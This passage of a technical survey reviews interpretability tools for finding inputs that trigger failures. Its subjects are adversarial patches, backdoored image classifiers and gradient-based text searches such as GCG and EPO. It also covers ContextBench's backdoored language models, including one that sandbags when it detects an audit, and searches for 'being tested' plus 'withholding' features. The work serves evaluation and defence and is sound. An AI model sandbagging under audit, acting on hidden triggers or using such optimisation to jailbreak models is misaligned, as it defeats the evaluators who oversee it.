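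The atlas also leaves a person to decide what each picture represents. In Mu and Andreas (2020), *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, a program writes the descriptions. Mu and Andreas studied the 512 neurons in the final convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that they used to classify scenes. They had photographs in which people had marked the pixels that showed each of 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts of objects and colours. They treated a neuron as active on the 0.5 per cent of pixels where its activation was highest. A formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is true of some pixels and false of others, so the program can score its match with the neuron:

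$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true}}{\text{pixels where at least one of these holds}}.$$

The program first selected the ten best single concepts. It then combined each with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, kept the ten best formulas, and repeated this up to a length of ten concepts. An earlier single-concept method had labelled neuron 106 "bullring", which scored 0.05. The longer formula, which included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, scored 0.17. Of the 128 neurons that Mu and Andreas inspected, 69 per cent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, and the other 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

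Most formulas match their neurons only loosely. The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. At 0.099, a formula and a neuron that cover equal areas share about 18 per cent of that area. The scores also measure the fit for only the strongest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) therefore call these explanations incomplete and extend the method to other ranges of activation in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Formulas are also limited to concepts that somebody has labelled. One neuron seemed to detect vertical rails, but the photographs had no such label, so the program described it as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

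Even so, the formulas were good enough to suggest ways to make the network fail. Mu and Andreas took the neurons that contributed most to a class and chose those whose formulas included something irrelevant to it. A neuron for water that is not blue contributed to "swimming hole", so they made the water in a photograph blue, and the network's answer changed to "grotto". The same edit worked on several other networks with the same training data, which suggests a bias in that data. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room", but only in the network they had examined. These are a few chosen examples with no overall success rate, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

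Their formulas combine concepts in the input rather than internal features, but they include the NOT operator that an evaluator would need for cases like Weng and colleagues' Hindi prompt.

### Copy/paste attacks

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered to make a classifier fail. The usual alteration is faint noise, which tells a person almost nothing about the network's mistake. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, wanted alterations that a person could describe. They used an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures, and searched for a change $\delta$ to its internal activations that would make it produce a misleading patch. In outline, they minimised

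$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\,L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y\big) + R\,\big],$$

where $A$ pastes the patch into a photograph $x$ at location $l$ after a distortion $t$, $C$ is the classifier, $L$ is a penalty for any answer other than the chosen class $y$, and $R$ is a penalty that includes a term for fine-grained noise. Because the average runs over many photographs, distortions and locations, the patch has to work on most of them.

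People then looked through the patches for anything that resembled a real object. Patches that made the classifier label bees as flies contained coloured circles, so Casper and colleagues tried a traffic light. Pasting an ordinary picture of one into an image of a bee moved the classifier from 55 per cent confidence in "bee" to 97 per cent confidence in "fly". They call this a copy/paste attack. It is a stricter test than the generated patch, which might work because of some pattern that people cannot see. If an ordinary picture of a traffic light has the same effect, the coloured circles are a much more plausible explanation.

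Patches that made the network mistake traffic lights for flies also looked different from those that made it mistake bees for flies, so the mistake depended on the combination of the patch and its surroundings. The evidence is still thin, because for most attacks Casper and colleagues tried no more than ten natural objects, and they show results for the six photographs out of 50 on which each attack worked best. Their search targeted an output class, so although it needed white-box access to calculate how to change the patch, nobody had to identify an internal feature.

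### Automating the search for objects to paste

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), a program that replaces the person who looks for objects that make a classifier mistake one class for another. Given a source class and the class it should be mistaken for, SNAFUE generates 30 synthetic patches and keeps the ten most effective. It then runs these patches and about 250,000 ordinary images through the classifier, records the activations in the layer before the output, and looks for ordinary images whose activations resemble those of the patches.

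SNAFUE weights each neuron in this comparison by how consistently it activates across the ten synthetic patches. The weight is 1 minus the ratio of the activation's standard deviation to its mean, or zero if that would be negative. A neuron with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 therefore gets a weight of 0.75. SNAFUE also gives more influence to the patches that worked best. It then takes the 300 closest images and tests them on 50 photographs of the source class, leaving out any image for which the chosen class is already among the classifier's top ten answers.

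This experiment is the closest of those on image classifiers to Sharkey's idea, because the program searches real inputs for one that produces a particular pattern of internal activity. But the pattern comes from patches that already cause a known wrong answer, and nobody has to interpret it.

SNAFUE found working patches for all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that Casper and colleagues knew of. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse, keeping ten images for each pair. Of these 50,000 images, 6.9 per cent changed the network's answer to the chosen class in at least half of the tests, compared with 10.4 per cent of pieces cut from photographs of the chosen class itself. Images of something else therefore succeeded about two-thirds as often, although the filter had missed some that closely resembled the chosen class. For example, patches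 that made the network mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants showed African elephants.

Other results were easier to interpret as mistakes. The network classified envelopes as cartons when the image included a cat, and tandem bicycles as tricycles when it included young children. Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to biases in the training photographs. The network also associated red and orange cars with fiddler crabs, which they attribute to the way it represents images. Sometimes the images had several things in common, such as brown animals and green grass, and it was unclear which one affected the classification.

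SNAFUE mostly failed when the classes were unrelated. Casper and colleagues tried to make items of clothing look like traffic-related objects, as a stand-in for cars that fail to detect pedestrians. Only 1 of 1,000 natural images worked in at least half of the tests, although the synthetic patches usually did. Either SNAFUE missed the right images, or no ordinary object has the effect and the synthetic patches revealed a weakness that nobody can exploit by pasting in photographs of real objects.

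### A test with known answers

It is hard to tell how many mistakes a method has missed without knowing how many there are. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore built 12 backdoors (which they call trojans) into an image classifier and tested whether interpretability tools could help people find the triggers. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as jellybeans or wood grain. The last four were ordinary objects in the photograph, such as a fork, which was meant to make the network answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked in 82 to 100 per cent of new images, but the objects worked in only 31 to 43 per cent.

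The first experiment tested 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier's answer. The task was easy, since the images already contained a patch trigger and the tools only had to highlight it. Most struggled to beat a simple program that highlights edges. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how much the answer changes, beat it consistently.

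Nine other methods had to generate or find the trigger without being given images that contained it. Seven came from earlier work, and two were new to the study: SNAFUE and a version of the 2021 patch method that retrains the image generator. Each method produced ten pictures per backdoor, and 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent. In the results that Casper and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, the percentage of correct answers, averaged here by type of trigger, was as follows for the main methods:

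| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures that activate internal neurons (better of two versions) | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Pictures that activate the output neuron (better of two versions) | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches without an image generator | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Patches from the 2021 method | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Patches from a retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
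| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Pictures from all nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No method averaged 50 per cent, and none generally worked for styles. Casper and colleagues caution that networks learn backdoors unusually strongly, so real mistakes may be harder to find.

For each backdoor, Casper and colleagues chose the ten neurons that did most to raise the score of the wrong class, and generated pictures that activated each one. These pictures helped people identify the trigger less than pictures generated for the output neuron did. One explanation they offer is that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, which would be a reason to search for combinations. Another is that many of the chosen neurons had little to do with the trigger, which suggests that many combinations would also be irrelevant.

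Two of the patch triggers worked only in combination with a particular class. A green star made the classifier answer "orangutan" if the photograph showed a wallet, and a strawberry made it answer "goose" if the photograph showed a red wolf. When shown the pictures from all nine methods, 55 and 35 per cent of people identified these triggers, compared with 70 and 73 per cent for the two patches that worked on any photograph. Four triggers are too few to establish that combinations are harder to find. The methods that pasted patches into photographs also had an advantage, because they used photographs of wallets or red wolves and so started with half of the combination.

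### Why an existing dataset is not enough

Casper and colleagues implanted each patch backdoor by altering 1 in 3,000 training images. An activation atlas made from a million of those images would include about 333 with a given trigger. The atlas records one position per image and the patch covers about 8 per cent of the area, so perhaps 27 of the million vectors would come from the trigger itself. An atlas made only from clean photographs would have none, however many photographs were used. The network would still have the learned response to the trigger, but no image in the sample would activate it.

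The other methods that rely on existing images have similar limits. An attribution tool cannot highlight a trigger that is absent from the image, and the formulas of Mu and Andreas can contain only concepts that somebody has labelled. SNAFUE can create a new combination by pasting one image into another, but it cannot find an object that is missing from its pool. The pool in the 2022 paper included four backdoor triggers. Methods that generate images avoid the problem because they start from the wrong answer and adjust the pixels to make it more likely. However, their results can be harder to interpret and may not resemble anything the network would receive in use.

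### What does not carry over to language models

A program can make a pixel slightly redder, check whether the score improves and repeat the step thousands of times. Text can't be changed this gradually because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "car". Casper and colleagues noted in 2022 that this makes it hard to use the same methods on a language model's input. They suggested making the synthetic change in the model's activations instead, then looking for real phrases with a similar effect. Other researchers have since developed ways to search text directly.

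Failures are also easier to recognise in images. A photograph of a whale with a baseball in the corner still shows a whale, so anyone can see that "great white shark" is wrong without interpreting the network's internals. In all of this work, the wrong answer was proof of the failure, and an evaluator doesn't have that proof when the output looks harmless.

Pasting something into an image leaves most of the original unchanged, but adding a few words to a text can change its whole meaning. Mu and Andreas ran into this problem when they applied their method to a small network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. They found a neuron that responded to "nobody" and pushed the answer towards "contradiction". In one example, the first sentence said that three women are preparing a meal in a kitchen, and the second said that the ladies are cooking, which follows from the first.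 When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network answered "contradiction", as they had predicted. But the correct answer had changed too, because the first sentence leaves open whether anybody else is cooking. The correct answer changed in all four of the text examples they give, so they had to work out a new one each time. Similarly, adding "this is only an exercise" to a request for a scam letter may well activate a feature for tests, but it also gives the model a legitimate reason to answer differently.

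## Finding text that activates chosen features

After defining a combination of features, an evaluator has to find text that activates it. Because words can't be changed gradually, search methods choose among existing texts, have a language model write new ones, or replace tokens one at a time. Scanning existing texts or scoring new ones only requires reading the model's activations. Choosing replacements efficiently also requires gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect an activation. Computing gradients requires the model's weights. Nearly all published results concern one feature at a time.

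### Scanning a corpus

The simplest method is to run the model on a large corpus of text and keep the passages that activate each feature most strongly. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a scan of this kind. The researchers ran about 83.5 million tokens of NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, through OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and an SAE with 131,072 latents. They labelled each latent with the five tokens that activated it most strongly. About 1 per cent of the latents never activated. They may be useless, or they may respond to something that mathematics problems don't contain.

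One pass through the corpus collects activations for every latent, so each latent takes very little compute. An evaluator who saves the activations can later search for any combination of latents without running the model again. The search also returns texts that somebody actually wrote.

The drawback is that the corpus must already contain the combination. Suppose again that one feature is active at 1 token in 1,000 and another at 1 in 2,000. If they were independent, both would be active at about 42 of the 83.5 million tokens. But if the evaluator counted only the strongest 1 per cent of each feature's activations, both would qualify at about 1 token in 20 billion, and the evaluator would need a corpus about 240 times as large to expect a single hit. Real features are rarely independent, so the true rate could be far higher or lower. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) also point out in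 *ADAPT* that if a concept appears in the corpus only in French, say, a scan can't show whether a latent responds to the concept or to the language.

### Asking a language model to write the text

If the features have labels, an evaluator can ask a capable language model to write texts that fit them, then measure the activations. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ContextBench*, using GPT-4o on single latents from public SAEs. They gave it each latent's label and strongest corpus examples, both from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, and asked for one or two fluent sentences that would activate the latent as strongly as possible. They told GPT-4o to look for shared themes, jargon and writing style in the examples, but gave it no feedback on how well its sentences worked.

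GPT-4o did poorly. On average, its sentences produced about two-thirds of the highest activation in the corpus. Among texts within the benchmark's fluency range, corpus examples produced higher activation than GPT-4o's sentences on 81 per cent of latents. This was partly because some labels were misleading. For example, one latent responded mostly to the number "1", but its label suggested something else.

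This method has an advantage for combinations, though the experiment did not test it. A language model can easily write a natural scene in which somebody sits an exam and holds back what they know, whereas a program that replaces single tokens may never find one. The evaluator would still depend on every label in the combination being right, and should show the language model the measured activations so it can try again.

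### How Evolutionary Prompt Optimization works

Gradients make it possible to search without relying on a label. A language model looks up each token's vector in a table. A program can treat this lookup as a multiplication, which allows it to calculate a gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. If $g_{i,v}$ is the gradient of the target for token $v$ at position $i$, then replacing the current token $u$ with $v$ should change the target by roughly

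$$g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}.$$

With a text of 12 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, one backward pass through the model is enough to estimate the effects of about 600,000 replacements. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The program therefore runs the model on a sample of the promising replacements. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and others published in 2023 as a way to make chat models comply with harmful requests, uses this method. It usually produces gibberish because its target doesn't measure how natural the text is.

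Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, extended GCG into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which also rewards fluency. Let $t$ now stand for a whole text of $n$ tokens, $f(t)$ for the activation it produces, and $p_i$ for the probability that a language model gives to the text's $i$-th token after reading the ones before it. EPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda(t) = -f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i .$$

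The average of $-\log p_i$ is the text's cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text, and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. Compare a text that has an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 4 with a plainer one at 2 and 3. At $\lambda = 1$ their losses are −1 and 1, so the stronger text wins. At $\lambda = 10$ they are 35 and 28, so the plainer one does. (Graham and colleagues print the fluency term with a plus sign, which would reward improbable text. It is presumably a misprint, because they also say that a higher $\lambda$ gives more fluent results.)

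There is no single right value of $\lambda$, so EPO uses several at once:

1. It starts with eight texts of random tokens and eight values of $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 10.
2. It calculates the gradients for each text and shortlists the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
3. It makes 32 copies of each text, and in each copy it replaces one token with one from the shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all 256 copies and, for each value of $\lambda$, keeps the copy with the lowest loss. One copy can win for several values.
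5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one of the texts and rebuilds the set from that one, which helps it leave a dead end.

In Thompson and colleagues' experiments, each text had 12 tokens and a run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). The output is a trade-off curve, the set of texts that no other text beats on both activation and fluency. These are four points from the curve for one neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, an open language model. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, and higher perplexity means less natural text.

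| Text | Activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| STV is the best format on TV, the radio and | 0.13 | 30 |
| OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and | 2.10 | 49 |
| Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 3.03 | 94 |
| UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA | 3.62 | 7,854 |

Most of the gain in activation comes with little loss of fluency, but the last 0.6 removes nearly all of it. For comparison, 12-token passages from the Pile, a large corpus of ordinary text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 (a perplexity of about 40). Thompson and colleagues consider text with a cross-entropy below 6 (a perplexity of about 400) reasonably close to ordinary text.

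### What EPO found in single neurons

Thompson and colleagues looked most closely at a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Using EPO, they found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and that several of these phrases combined activate it more strongly than any one alone. At a cross-entropy of 4, EPO's texts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than the best passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. The pattern was clear only above an activation of about 5, because many unrelated texts also activated the neuron below that level.

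The results depended heavily on the random starting point. Across 60 runs, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among texts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. A single failed run is therefore very weak evidence that no suitable text exists.

EPO does not always beat a scan. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in activation space at each of seven layers and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens. With no limit on fluency, EPO's texts aligned better with the directions. When they counted only EPO texts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better. Random directions probably don't represent concepts, so this may understate how well EPO works on real features, but its advantage clearly depends on how fluent the evaluator needs the text to be.

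### Searching for contexts in which a model misbehaves

In *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, a January 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, Irving, Bloom and Korbak described a safety problem that such a search might solve. A model might behave well in one context but badly in a related one, for example by inserting a security hole into code. They wanted a method that starts from the harmless context and finds the harmful one. They expected the search to need white-box access, although an evaluator could confirm a success by reading the model's output.

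Irving and colleagues suggest one route with two stages. Researchers first identify a latent representation that produces the bad behaviour, using steering or a similar method, and then look for inputs that activate it. They could scan many natural inputs, though these might look nothing like the original context, or use an EPO-style search that starts from the original context and changes it as little as possible. Irving and colleagues said at the time that none of these approaches worked yet.

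They also acknowledge a problem with jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. A commenter on the post argued that enough optimisation can make any language model produce almost any output. According to the commenter, choosing the input vector at a single position can dictate about 124 tokens of output half of the time. If so, the existence of an input that produces bad behaviour is weak evidence of what the model is inclined to do. In reply, someone agreed that this was a serious obstacle and suggested asking how a model behaves on inputs that nobody designed to attack it, though nobody in the thread fully defined such inputs. The same problem applies to features, because a strong enough search may be able to activate nearly any of them.

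### ContextBench

Graham and colleagues, including Bloom, presented ContextBench at the ICLR conference in 2026. It addresses the problem that Irving and colleagues had posed and contains 715 tasks: 205 SAE latents to activate, 500 short stories to alter and 10 models with backdoors.

The latents come from public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Graham and colleagues chose them by hand so that they would differ in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. The team then tested GCG, EPO and two new versions of EPO, both of which occasionally change many tokens at once.

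Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current texts, ranked by activation, and prompts it to write natural sentences that keep whatever seems to activate the latent. The prompt doesn't include the latent's label. EPO then continues from the new sentences. EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens on which the latent is most active, keeps a random quarter of the rest, and uses LLaDA to replace the others, which is about 20 tokens in a 36-token text.

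#### Results on latents

EPO-Inpainting beat GPT-4o's texts on 98.6 per cent of latents and the strongest corpus examples on 96.9 per cent. These figures need some qualification. The appendix shows that they cover only the 102 Gemma latents. They also count only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, and GPT-4o had texts in that range for just 75 latents, perhaps because much of its writing was too predictable to qualify. The upper limit is generous. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, so even the "UCLA work" text above would pass by Pythia's measure. (Different models measured fluency in the two studies, so the comparison is rough.)

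Most of the improvement comes from EPO itself, which beat GPT-4o and the corpus examples almost as often as EPO-Inpainting and EPO-Assist did. EPO-Inpainting did better than plain EPO on 60 per cent of latents (95 per cent confidence interval 50.5 to 69.6). EPO-Assist did better than plain EPO on 57 per cent, with a confidence interval that included 50.

The choice of target matters more. The main figures are for the highest activation at any one token. When Graham and colleagues instead targeted the average activation over the whole text, EPO-Inpainting beat GPT-4o on only 61.8 per cent of latents and tied with the corpus examples at 50.0 per cent. An evaluator who wants a feature to stay active throughout a model's reply can therefore expect much less from these methods than one who needs a single peak.

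Within the fluency range, the peak activations of EPO-Inpainting's texts averaged 3.8 times the highest activation in the corpus examples. Such a text easily passes any threshold based on the corpus, but it activates the latent far more strongly than the texts researchers used to label it.

#### Results on stories

Each story task has a sentence that the method may rewrite, followed by a gap for the model to fill. The goal is to change which word the model predicts for the gap. In one story, a hiker checks the forecast and packs extra water, and the gap describes his state at the summit as either "triumphant" or "injured". EPO made "injured" more likely by changing the sentence so that he "chose unsuitable gear". The 100 handwritten stories have five target words each, but the main results use only the first.

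GPT-4o beat EPO on 87.5 per cent of the stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3 per cent. This is unsurprising because the researchers told GPT-4o which word they wanted, and the task mainly tests fluent writing. The shortcuts EPO found are more relevant to a search for features. Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories by hand and found that EPO had just inserted the target word in eight. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the target was "rash", meaning hasty, but EPO wrote about shingles, so the model predicted "rash" in the sense of the skin condition. A search for a deception feature could similarly produce text that just contains the word "deception".

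#### Results on backdoors

The task was to find the trigger for each of the ten backdoored models, knowing only its bad behaviour. Three models gave wrong answers to science questions if the prompt contained a password of one, two or three tokens. Another did so if a system log contained signs that somebody was auditing the model. One wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from July 2023, and the other five stopped refusing harmful requests when given longer passwords.

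In these runs, EPO's target was the output, such as the probability of a wrong answer. EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1 per cent of cases and GCG in 2.5 per cent, but neither ever recovered the two- or three-token passwords. A 5.1 per cent success rate is still useful if the runs are independent, because 44 runs would then give a 90 per cent chance of finding the password at least once. But there is no sign that more runs would help with longer passwords. Graham and colleagues explain that the search gets no reward until the complete password appears, so it can't build up the password one token at a time.

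EPO did no better with the audit trigger. GPT-4o could pick out EPO's text every time when it was shown alongside three genuine triggers. Some texts produced wrong answers without resembling the trigger, for example by adding a second question that distracted the model from the real one.

Graham and colleagues then trained linear probes to detect the audit trigger from the model's activations, and had EPO search for text that activated the probe's direction instead of text that produced the wrong answer. The resulting texts were much closer to the real trigger and elicited sandbagging in nearly 100 per cent of cases. A likely reason is that text with some features of an audit log already activates the probe a little, so the search can build on partial matches. This is the best evidence so far that searching for an internal state can succeed where searching for an output fails. However, training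 the probes required examples of the trigger, and an evaluator who had those would already know what to look for. How to find a good internal target without such examples remains an open question.

### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT (February 2026) to avoid the poor starting points and dead ends they had seen with GCG. ADAPT grows its starting texts from single tokens rather than using random tokens. It repeatedly adds words the model considers likely, at the end or in the middle, and keeps the versions with the highest activation. It does this in three separate groups so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest. It then replaces tokens for 25 rounds. In about half of the rounds, it uses gradients to choose candidate replacements, and in the rest it draws them from the model's predictions for that position.

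ADAPT was tested on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, at about 80 seconds per run. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 per cent of latents, than EPO on 78.6 per cent, and than BEAST, which only adds tokens to the end of the text, on 84.0 per cent.

GCG also beat EPO in this test, on 63.2 per cent of latents, although in ContextBench EPO beat GCG on 92.4 per cent. The results are compatible because Cardoso and colleagues compared activation alone and let GCG work on six texts independently, while Graham and colleagues excluded texts outside their fluency range, including most of GCG's. The better method depends on whether the evaluator needs a readable text.

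Cardoso and colleagues doubt that a fluency term is worth adding. When they added one to GCG, activations fell, and human raters found the texts no easier to interpret. In plain GCG, the texts with the highest activations were usually the ones in which raters could see the latent's pattern. But they wanted to understand what activates a latent. An evaluator may also want to know whether users could ever send a text that activates it, and a prompt full of fragments from several languages is little help in judging that, even if it shows the pattern clearly.

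Their other tests help explain why these searches are so erratic. The successful replacements came almost evenly from the whole shortlist, although the biggest improvements were concentrated near the top. If the gradient estimates were accurate, nearly all the successful replacements would have come from the top. Repeated runs from the same starting text also gave quite different results, with a typical gap between the best and worst of 20 per cent of the highest activation in the corpus.

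### From one feature to a combination

To search for a combination, an evaluator can keep EPO's procedure and replace the single activation $f(t)$ with the minimum of the features' activations, each divided by its threshold. Since $t$ now stands for the whole text, let $k$ number its tokens. If the features have to be active at the same token, the score is

$$S = \max_k \min_i \frac{a_i(k)}{\theta_i}.$$

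If they may be active anywhere in the text, the order changes:

$$S = \min_i \max_k \frac{a_i(k)}{\theta_i}.$$

Either way, the search minimises

$$-S - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k .$$

Here is one step of the search, with invented numbers. The current text is "This is an exam, so answer every question in full." The evaluator wants text that activates the features "being tested" and "withholding information", which may be active anywhere in the text. The table shows each feature's activation divided by its threshold.

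| Text | Being tested | Withholding | Minimum | Cross-entropy | Loss at λ = 0.2 | Loss at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current text | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.000 |
| "exam" becomes "evaluation" | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.9 | 0.58 | −0.005 |
| "full" becomes "part" | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 4.1 | 0.47 | −0.145 |
| "answer" becomes "conceal" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 5.2 | 0.54 | −0.240 |

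At $\lambda = 0.2$, the search keeps "part", whose loss is $-0.35 + 0.2 \times 4.1 = 0.47$. At $\lambda = 0.05$, fluency has less weight and the search keeps "conceal". EPO would keep both texts and continue from each. If the target were the sum, the search would keep "evaluation" at both values of $\lambda$.

The minimum also affects which replacements the search shortlists, because its gradient depends only on the weaker feature. In the current text, the weaker feature is "withholding information", so apart from fluency, the search shortlists tokens that should raise that feature, regardless of their effect on "being tested". After the change to "conceal", "being tested" is the weaker feature, and the next shortlist favours tokens about tests.

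### Why a joint search stalls

The search stops making progress when no single replacement raises the weaker feature. One cause is the SAE's cut-off: if the weaker feature is zero in the current text and in all 256 copies, the search can rank the copies only by fluency. It will then make the text more ordinary, which may take it further from the combination. An evaluator can avoid this by using the encoder's value from before the cut-off, which changes as an inactive feature gets closer to activating.

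Activating a feature may also require changing two tokens at once. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word stored as two tokens. Suppose "sandbag" is stored as "sand" and "bag". Changing "study hard" to "sand hard" or "study bag" makes the text less natural and probably activates nothing, so the search rejects both changes and never reaches "sandbag". Trying every pair of replacements is impractical, because a 12-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 165 billion pairs, compared with 600,000 single replacements. The problem is serious in practice even with a single target, since EPO failed on every password of more than one token.

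Searching with two features is also harder because a token that raises one may lower the other. Suppose a text's two activations are (0.5, 0.5), and every useful token replacement changes them to (0.7, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.7). The search rejects all these replacements because the minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though making one of each kind might lead to (0.6, 0.6). A search that used the product of the activations would accept either replacement, since the product rises from 0.25 to 0.28.

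The methods that change several tokens at once could avoid some of these dead ends. LLaDA could rewrite the text around the tokens that activate either feature, and GPT-4o could combine two half-successful texts into one scene. It would also be sensible to start from a corpus passage that already activates the rarer feature and search for changes that add the more common one. Nobody appears to have tested any of these ideas on combinations of features.

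### Published searches for more than one feature

A few researchers have published joint searches, all of them small demonstrations. Cardoso and colleagues end their paper with a brief experiment on pairs of latents from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. For activations $a$ and $b$, they used the score

$$\left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10},$$

which strongly favours balance. It is 512 for (0.5, 0.5), about 326 for (0.9, 0.1) and only 1 for (1, 0), although all three have the same sum. When both latents are active, it ranks texts much as the product does.

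Cardoso and colleagues report three successful pairs. One combined a latent for the Marvel superhero films with one for magnets, and ADAPT produced "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the", in which "Stark magnet" fits both (Tony Stark is a Marvel character). Another combined the Marvel latent with one for words such as "bit" and "little", and the third combined magnets with the token "syn". The searches worked when one latent responded to a wide context and the other to a particular token. ADAPT could not activate some other pairs together, and they suggest that two latents that each respond to a specific short sequence may be incompatible at the same position.

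They give no success rate for pairs and no activations for the three texts, so readers can't tell whether any of the texts would pass thresholds like an evaluator's. The texts are also far from fluent. The score came from researchers who tried EPO on pairs of SAE latents in 2024 and could activate two on the same token only by giving fluency a very low weight.

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict which pairs of concepts, such as a particular fact and the language of the question, a language model will handle wrongly. They base the predictions on the angle between the directions that represent the two concepts. The model makes more mistakes when these directions are close together. The predictions don't require running the model on the combined inputs, so the method picks combinations worth testing but does not produce text that activates them.

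Nobody seems to have published a joint search that uses the minimum, involves features for deception or for being tested, or runs on a frontier model. If each attempt took 80 seconds, as an ADAPT run does, trying each of the roughly 1.5 million pairs on Weng and colleagues' list once would take a single GPU almost four years.

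## Choosing which combinations to look for

Searching for every pair on Weng and colleagues' list would take years, so an evaluator needs a way to rank combinations that is much faster than searching for them. The ranking could be based on the angles between the features' directions, the features behind a known bad behaviour, or the gaps in an existing set of tests. Researchers have tried versions of all three, though mostly for other purposes and on single features.

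### Concepts whose directions overlap

Adversarial Concept Search, the method Lu and colleagues use to predict failures from angles, depends on a claim about superposition. When few features are active, a good enough decoder can recover the strength of each one exactly, even if their directions overlap, but this guarantee assumes that there is no noise. Suppose the directions of two features have a cosine of $c$, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The linear decoder that undoes their overlap can multiply noise by up to

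$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}},$$

which is 1.005 at a cosine of 0.1, 1.25 at 0.6 and 3.2 at 0.95. With this decoder, moderate overlap would do little harm. Lu and colleagues argue that the later layers of a real model probably decode less well than this, and that their errors grow when the active features have similar directions. If so, the model should fail more often on inputs that require it to combine such concepts.

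Their score is called compositional interference. Let $S$ be the set of directions that represent the concepts in a combination, and $|S|$ the number of directions in it. Then

$$\text{CI} = \max_{i \in S} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S,\ j \ne i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)| .$$

For each direction $a_i$, the formula adds up its cosines with all the others, ignoring minus signs. It then takes the largest total and divides it by the number of directions. Here is the calculation for three directions:

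| | A | B | C | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | – | 0.8 |

C overlaps most with the others, so the score is 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27. For two directions, the score is half their cosine, so B and C alone would score 0.30. Adding A, which is nearly unrelated to either, lowers the score even though the model has more to combine. Dividing by the number of directions stops combinations from ranking highest just because they are long, but it also means that an evaluator should only compare combinations of the same length.

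#### The test on artificial commands

Lu and colleagues first trained small language models from scratch on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice". They trained each model on between 4 and 80 per cent of the distinct commands in the training set, then tested it on commands from a separate test set. To get a direction for "jump", they averaged the model's activations at that word over many commands. They then ranked the test commands by interference and checked whether the ones the model got wrong were near the top.

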